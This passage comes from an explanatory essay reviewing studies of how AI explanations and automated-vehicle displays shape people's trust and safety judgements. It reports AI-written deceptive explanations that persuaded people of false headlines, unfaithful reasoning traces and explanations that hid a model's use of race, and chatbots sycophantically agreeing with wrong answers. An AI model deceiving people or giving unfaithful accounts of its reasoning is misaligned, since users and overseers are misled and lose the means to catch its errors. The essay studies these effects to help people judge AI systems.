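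Maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points on the pictures the AI got wrong, and made them slightly worse on the ones it got right. Across all the pictures, the theory's forecasts correlated with people's answers at 0.86. Some of that agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group without maps. But adding the comparison with people's own outlines significantly improved the forecasts.

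If people read other displays in the same way, they judge an explanation by how closely it resembles their own reasoning. This helps them notice when the model has done something odd, provided the explanation is faithful. But an unfaithful explanation that resembles their reasoning will reassure them. The shaded phrases in the boy's essay would reassure his mother in this way, because she might have praised the same phrases.

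### Flawed reasoning traces

A reasoning trace gives people more to check than a map does. In *Critical or Compliant?* (November 2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one picture of a moral situation with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. They left some traces sound and edited the others to remove a step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. They also varied whether the verdict was correct according to the benchmark that supplied the situations.

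Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system with similar judgements. The d′ column, calculated from the published rates, shows how well participants distinguished each kind of flawed trace from the sound ones.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
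| Sound | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were fairly good at noticing contradictions and invented details, but they missed most of the omissions, which leave no visible error in the text. Omissions were also the most common error when the researchers examined the unedited reasoning of six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the traces. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating.

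People's agreement with the system's verdict correlated strongly with their trust in it (0.82), and the researchers call agreement the dominant influence on trust. The correlation can't establish this, since some people may have agreed with the verdict because they trusted the reasoning. Contradictions and invented details in the reasoning also lowered trust by about a point.

Errors lowered trust mainly when people noticed them. Among people shown flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, almost as high as people shown sound reasoning did. A parent who overlooks a gap in a chatbot's reasoning may therefore trust the chatbot about as much as if the reasoning were sound.

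Confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but average trust stayed at 2.70. These percentages are too low to come from the flawed traces alone, so they seem to include the sound ones, where reporting an error was a false alarm. Confident wording may have made people less likely to report errors, real or not. The form asked everyone to look for errors, which chatbot apps don't normally do, so ordinary users may well miss more.

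Readers can follow every sentence of a model's reasoning trace and still misunderstand how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 graduates 50 questions about traces from two models solving simple maths problems. For each question, participants saw a marked sentence in the trace and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change what the model wrote there. The researchers had found the answers by removing each sentence and rerunning the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

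In one example, about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a difference, but removing the obvious choice, an earlier sentence that gives the distance, did not. The model could still find the distance in the original problem, so the test measures whether the model could do without a sentence, which isn't quite the same as whether it used that sentence. Even so, the results suggest that people shouldn't treat a trace as a record of causes.

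### Deceptive explanations

A well-written explanation can also support a false conclusion. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how AI explanations affected the beliefs of 1,192 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Around half the verdicts were wrong. About half the participants also saw explanations that the language model GPT-3 had written to support the verdicts, whether right or wrong.

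For headlines, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points when the headline was true and 0.29 when it was false. This is the result in the paper's title, but it doesn't necessarily mean the deceptive explanations were better arguments, because someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't registered this comparison before the experiment.

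Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations avoids the problem, because both push people in the same direction. Wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation, which raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

People were somewhat protected against explanations whose reasons didn't support the conclusion. Such explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than logically valid ones did, though they made no significant difference for true headlines. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

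One of the published trivia examples wrongly treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, though flight recorders are orange. The results above come from the headlines, so this error doesn't affect them.

### Reassurance about a biased model

The nearly tenfold rise in trust mentioned earlier comes from *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019). Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it to help judges with bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which the students had said it should ignore. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations.

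| What the students saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation that included race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| Explanation that left out race, gender and the key facts about criminal history | 70% |
| Explanation that left out race and gender but included criminal history | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means previous jail time and missed court dates, which the students considered most relevant. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. Because the question is about deployment, it is closer to a safety judgement than a trust rating is.

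All three explanations matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. An explanation can therefore predict what a model will do and still give the wrong reasons, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. The instructions warned students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation didn't mention race or gender trusted the model. When six other students could explore different explanations, only one trusted the model. That is promising, but six people are too few to show that exploration protects against misleading explanations.

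Accurate information can have a similar effect if it omits the main point. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), 83 people assessed a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note on who built it. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

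People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and they trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more information. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions. The extra information also made people rate the model as fairer on race, but it didn't significantly change their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

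The accuracy statistics were correct but misleading. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The mother would need a similar comparison to interpret a claim such as "94% of replies were safe", because if most messages are harmless, a chatbot could reach that figure while handling every message about self-harm badly.

### Do practitioners do better?

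Training in machine learning doesn't reliably solve these problems. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn how they used two popular tools for explaining predictions. Yang and colleagues' summary of the results is that practitioners sometimes read too much into explanations, in ways that supported false beliefs, and sometimes made too little use of them because they lacked context.

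In experiments, people with technical knowledge have shown little sign of an advantage. About half the participants in the 2022 dog-breed study had trained a model before, but they still didn't reject the faulty one without a warning. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), saliency maps didn't detectably help people familiar with machine learning choose between models, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

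In a more direct comparison by Levy and colleagues, participants with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28% on the questions about reasoning traces, and those with other degrees scored 30%. Practitioners do have an advantage that this test didn't measure, because they can change the model or its input and run it again, while a parent usually has only the finished display.

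### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Some experiments, including one by Vasconcelos and colleagues that Danry and colleagues cite, have found that explanations make people rely less on wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that checking a hard explanation saves no effort. A wrong answer is easier to catch when the explanation points to something the reader can verify at a glance.

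Much of the difference between the studies could come from how easily people could check the explanation. In the experiment on reasoning traces, people could find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and most did, but they couldn't find a missing step this way. The law students could object to race as soon as they saw it listed, but not to something the explanation left out. People reading deceptive explanations of news headlines usually had no way to check the facts.

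Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they rely on an AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which these features reduced over-reliance. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments described earlier, seeing the model's workings no longer weakened people's corrections once they had priced each apartment themselves.

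Committing to an answer first probably helps most when people have their own evidence to base it on. The people in the headline experiment also gave their own ratings before they saw the AI's verdict, and deceptive explanations still changed their minds. Someone judging an unfamiliar headline may have only a hunch, whereas someone pricing an apartment can see that it has one bedroom and three bathrooms, and can keep that in mind when the model's estimate looks too high.

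Asking the mother to predict the wedges before she sees them could even backfire. If she expects her son's chatbot to be honest, a chart that agrees with her may seem more convincing, whether or not it is faithful. She would learn more if she were prompted to send the chatbot a message such as "I got 54 for 7 × 8, and I'm really proud of my working" and see whether it corrects the answer. This takes a minute, and she can judge the reply without relying on the chart.

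## Displays of what an automated vehicle perceives

A passenger in an automated car can check some displays by looking at the street. If the windscreen highlights detected pedestrians in red but not a woman at the kerb, the software has missed her. Like trait charts, these displays show part of a machine's internal state to people without technical training. Research on them measures safety judgements more directly than most chatbot research does, because experimenters ask passengers how safe they feel, and some record when people brake or take control.

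### What the displays show

The software in an automated car detects the objects around the car, predicts what they will do next, and plans a path. Designers can display the results of each stage and the software's confidence in them.

In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and the display colours the pixels to match. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) uses this display to show errors without a separate warning. An object that the network misses stays uncoloured, and one that it keeps reclassifying flickers. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt et al., 2025) suggests that coloured pixels may be more transparent about the software than boxes drawn around objects, because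 they are closer to how it works.

Displays of predictions usually leave more out. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), software calculated six possible paths for each nearby vehicle over the next three seconds, but the display showed only the most probable one. If an oncoming car had a 40% chance of going straight and a 35% chance of turning across the road, passengers would see only a straight line. The line's colour, which ranged from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), could show them that the software was unsure, but not that the alternative was dangerous.

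Some displays do not represent any internal state. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) added the vehicles' paths by hand in video-editing software, including the colours that supposedly indicated certainty. A real network predicted whether pedestrians would cross, but viewers saw only one of three icons, for crossing, staying on the pavement or unclear.

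Even the genuine outputs in these three studies came from software that wasn't driving the car. The researchers filmed journeys and processed the recordings afterwards, so a pedestrian the software missed couldn't have affected what the car did. The overlays could accurately show what a network detected, but not why the car braked.

### Uncertainty displays and takeovers

Earlier studies used simpler displays and measured what drivers did. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues showed drivers seven bars that indicated how well the automation could cope. Drivers who saw the bars took control sooner than those who didn't, but trusted the automation less. They could also spend longer on other tasks, so the bars may have helped them judge when to pay attention.

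In a simulator experiment from the same year, *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues used a simple human-like symbol to show that the automation was uncertain. They varied the automation's reliability and sometimes made it fail. When it failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. These drivers also knew more about the automation's limits and trusted it more.

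The bars lowered drivers' trust and the symbol raised it, but both displays helped drivers respond earlier. Trust ratings alone would have led to opposite conclusions about the two displays. Earlier takeovers show better judgement only if drivers don't also make more unnecessary ones.

Neither the bars nor the symbol indicated what the automation was uncertain about. Colley and colleagues criticised earlier displays for this in 2021 and used coloured overlays to try to show passengers the source of the uncertainty.

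### Experiments with coloured overlays

The first study used a simulation in which the colouring was always correct. Thirty-two people watched five 50-second videos of the same drive. One video had no display, and the other four coloured either road users alone or road users and signs, on a tablet or on the windscreen. Trust was highest when both were coloured on the windscreen, though the difference from no display just missed statistical significance (p = .051). People also felt more aware of the traffic with this version than with no display.

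In a more realistic test, 41 people watched a drive through a busy German city centre, once without a colour overlay and once with one produced by a real network, including its mistakes. Their ratings of their own awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0 with the overlay, but their trust hardly changed. The researchers didn't test whether people noticed more hazards. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* examined hazard perception and reports that partly coloured scenes usually worked as well as a realistic view and sometimes better.

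People also rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and signs more highly with the overlay, even though it exposed errors. Without the overlay, they saw no direct evidence that the car had detected anything. One participant had the opposite reaction, writing that the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works".

The 2022 and 2023 studies added predictions and planned paths, and each participant saw only one version of a video. The table gives the main results for trust and mental workload. The 2022 and 2023 trust ratings are out of 5, and the workload ratings are out of 20.

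| What the overlay showed | Study | People | Trust without and with it | Workload without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Colley and colleagues, 2021 | 41 | 3.31, 3.32 | No significant difference |
| Predictions for pedestrians and vehicles | Colley and colleagues, 2022 | 216 | No significant difference | 9.89, 12.40 |
| The car's own path, drawn by hand | Colley and colleagues, 2022 | 216 | 3.54, 3.11 | No significant difference |
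| The car's own path, calculated by software | Colley and colleagues, 2023 | 238 | 3.41, 3.71 | No significant difference |

Showing the car's planned path lowered trust in a 2022 study and raised it in a 2023 study. The videos and graphics also differed between the studies, so the results don't show that people can sense whether a path is genuine.

Participants in the 2022 study also rated how strongly they agreed that the car "recognizes all pedestrians/vehicles/signposts in every situation perfectly". For pedestrians, average agreement was 5.65 out of 7 without the predictions and 4.51 with them. No current network is perfect in every situation, so the lower rating is more accurate, and Colley and colleagues see signs of overtrust in their results. However, participants also found the screen much more cluttered with the predictions (4.16 against 2.53), which may be why they rated the car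 lower.

A display can also change people's opinion of something it doesn't show. In the 2023 study, people who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's steering at 5.93 out of 7, compared with 5.51 for those who didn't. They also rated its braking and acceleration higher. Everyone had watched the same journey, with a member of the research team driving. Someone who sees a detailed chart of a chatbot's personality might similarly think better of its medical advice.

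The evidence on perceived safety is weaker. The 2023 paper's abstract says that showing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer, but its results section reports no significant difference. In the 2022 paper, the effect of each overlay depended on which other overlays appeared with it, and no two versions differed significantly.

### Repeated use and displays tuned for trust

Passengers might react differently once they are used to a display. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 Americans watch an eight-minute commute every morning and evening for three days. Neural networks coloured the road users and signs, and icons showed predictions of whether pedestrians would cross. The researchers removed some duplicate detections to reduce flickering but left the other mistakes in.

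| | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.94 | 1.60 |

Mental workload didn't change significantly. Ten of the 25 people who wrote comments complained about incorrect visualisations. For instance, the software had labelled a statue as a person and missed people at a bus stop.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that seeing the software's uncertainty helped people form realistic expectations. But everyone saw the overlays, so trust may have risen because the car completed the same route six times without an accident. People could have learned from these journeys that detection errors don't matter. The errors didn't matter in the videos, where the network had no control over the car, but believing this could be dangerous in a car that relied on the network.

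Almost any display may make passengers feel safer. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) reports a virtual-reality study of four display designs with 20 people. All four designs raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, and they hardly differed from one another. The study had no placebo display, so it can't show how much of the increase came from what the displays showed.

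*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested software that adjusts a display to improve such ratings. Its 74 participants rated simulated journeys online over three days. On the first day, they had no display, a design by experts, a design of their own, or one that the software had adjusted over up to 20 rounds in response to their ratings. The software could change 16 settings, including whether to show detected objects. It then continued to adjust the design for some of the people with a display and left it unchanged for others. Continued adjustment improved ratings of trust, perceived safety, predictability, workload, acceptance and appearance.

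None of those ratings measures whether a passenger notices a mistake. If people feel safer when a flickering pedestrian is no longer coloured, software that maximises perceived safety would tend to remove the colour. Similarly, a company that adjusted a trait chart to win parents' trust might make the red wedges fainter.

*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested automated cars that communicated their confidence to pedestrians who wanted to cross the road. People felt safer when the car's confidence was high, as they should, and one said they would cross at 90% but wait at 20%. They also felt safer when the car communicated its confidence explicitly, and this effect did not differ significantly between high and low confidence. However, ten participants reported feeling less safe, and one found even 95% "insecure".

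### When the car or the display is wrong

In most of these experiments the car drove well throughout, so the results can't show whether a display helps people recognise when the car is about to make a mistake. To test that, researchers need to vary what the software detects as well as what the display shows.

| | Display marks the pedestrian | Display doesn't mark the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Software has detected the pedestrian | Justified reassurance | False alarm |
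| Software has missed the pedestrian | False reassurance | Useful warning |

An experiment could let passengers brake whenever they thought the car wouldn't stop. Comparing how often they braked when it was necessary and when it wasn't would give d′, the measure of how well they told the two situations apart. Beller's experiment comes closest to this design because its automation sometimes failed.

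*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) studied the opposite problem, in which the car drives correctly but gives wrong explanations of its driving. In simulated drives, wrong explanations made the 232 participants less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving, although the driving was identical. More serious errors had larger effects. A wrong explanation may be a good reason to worry if it comes from the system that controls the car. Passengers usually can't tell whether it does, and if separate software writes the explanations, they are wrong to mark down the driving.

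Some displays hide errors by being vague. If the software mistakes a van for a bus, "stopping for a bus" reveals the mistake, but "stopping for a vehicle" is still correct. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared abstract and specific explanations in cars with imperfect perception. The level of detail had no significant effect on how safe people felt, but it did affect how much they wanted to take over, which a measure of perceived safety alone would have missed.

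A display might also make people more forgiving of malfunctions. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two simulator studies that tracked trust during normal driving, takeover requests and malfunctions. Colley and colleagues cite it as evidence that transparency can prevent trust from falling after a malfunction. Steady trust is reasonable if the passenger now understands when the fault will occur and can prepare for it. Otherwise, the explanation may have prevented a sensible loss of trust.

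### Checking a display in fog

In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond differently to a display they can check. Twenty-eight drivers sat in a simulator where fog limited their view to 50 metres. The car overtook a slower vehicle four times, and drivers could cancel the manoeuvre by braking. Half the drivers had a screen that showed the road from above, including any traffic hidden by the fog.

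Half the drivers with this view met oncoming cars, so they could watch a car approach on the screen and see whether it came out of the fog at the right moment. They cancelled 18% of the overtaking manoeuvres. The other half met no oncoming traffic, so they couldn't tell whether a lane shown as empty was empty. This group and the two groups without the view cancelled an average of 68%.

Drivers who had the view but couldn't check it for oncoming cars had the least trust, even less than drivers without the view. The screen had correctly shown them the slower vehicle ahead, but this apparently didn't convince them that it would also show an oncoming car. Their caution was reasonable, because a system that is good at one kind of detection may be bad at another.

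The size of these differences is uncertain because each group had only seven drivers. More importantly, the car always avoided accidents, so every cancellation was unnecessary. The experiment shows that people accept more of a system's decisions after checking its display, but not that checking helps them reject bad ones.

### What a chatbot user can check

The mother looking at her son's trait chart is more like the drivers who saw an empty lane in the fog. She can read the chatbot's replies, but she can't tell from them whether "70% honest" is correct. Almost everyone would agree on whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, while two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply is kind or sycophantic. A car's mistake may also become obvious within seconds, but bad advice to a teenager can seem harmless for months.

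She may also be less cautious than those drivers, who had to decide within moments whether to let the car pull out into fog. Many of them refused. The participants in the MIT studies faced no such danger, and their ratings moved closer to the charts' scores even though they could not check those scores independently. It is unclear whether parents would be more sceptical when choosing a chatbot for a child.

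Passengers can't check everything a display shows. Some displays in the 2026 study marked cars hidden behind buildings. Passengers also can't confirm a predicted path until the other vehicle has moved, but that takes only a few seconds.

A chatbot display could make predictions of this kind. Instead of "40% sycophantic", it might read, "If your son gives a wrong answer and sounds confident, this chatbot will probably agree with him." The boy's mother could type in wrong answers that sound confident and count how often the chatbot agreed. If it usually did, she would have a reason to rely on the display for homework. She would still know little about how well it predicts the chatbot's response to a message about self-harm, just as the drivers who saw the vehicle ahead on the screen couldn't assume that the screen would show an oncoming car.
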